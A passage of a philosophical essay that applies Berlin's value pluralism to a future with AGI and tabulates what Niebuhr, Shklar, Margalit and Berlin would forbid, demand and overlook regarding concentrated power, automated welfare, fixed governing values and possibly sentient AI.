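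Berlin's premise, that values conflict, has the least to do with anyone's character or power. Wealth would remove the conflicts that come from scarcity, so a health minister would not have to choose between two hospitals. It would not help the parole board, which cannot both send the dying prisoner home and keep the court's promise to the victim's daughter. AGI could end such conflicts by persuading or engineering people to stop caring about one of the values, but Berlin would count that as a loss. If a superintelligent system announced the one true answer that a monist might hope for, people would still have to examine its argument, and Berlin would suspect that it had left something out.

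The table shows what each thinker would probably forbid, demand and overlook.

| Situation | Niebuhr | Shklar | Margalit | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people command the soldiers, police and officials | Forbids command without a rival. Demands a balance of power under a government. Overlooks how people with no power could create one. | Forbids arbitrary force. Demands divided command and court approval. Overlooks who carries out a judge's order. | Forbids making people live at a ruler's pleasure. Demands that they control their own lives. Overlooks how to restrain the ruler. | Forbids unlimited power. Demands limits no ruler may cross. Overlooks the institutions that would enforce them. |
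| Automated administration provides generously | Forbids leaving the amount to the owners' goodwill. Demands that recipients have power over it. Overlooks recipients too content to use it. | Forbids using payments to intimidate people. Demands a legal right to them. Overlooks comfort that weakens the will. | Forbids pointless tasks and decisions without reasons. Demands a chance of meaningful occupation. Overlooks gentle steering that humiliates nobody. | Forbids overriding choices in the name of a better self. Demands freedom to make mistakes. Overlooks who sets the payment. |
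| Nobody can revise the governing values | Forbids any generation the last word. Demands openness to correction. Overlooks how to protect the means of correction. | Forbids a fixed list of cruelties. Demands that new victims be heard. Overlooks a safe order that stays narrow. | Forbids freezing the list of protected groups. Demands remedies for new humiliations. Overlooks lost chances to improve. | Forbids a permanent ranking of values. Demands constant rebalancing above firm limits. Overlooks who interprets those limits. |
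| Some AI systems may be persons or able to suffer | Forbids owners to judge their own case. Demands outside scrutiny. Overlooks whether love extends to machines. | Forbids causing pain to sentient machines. Demands attention to likely victims. Overlooks persons who feel nothing. | Forbids treating self-respecting persons as things. Demands a hearing for their reasons. Overlooks which community they belong to. | Forbids dismissing aims that people can understand. Demands room for them among other values. Overlooks minds with unintelligible aims. |
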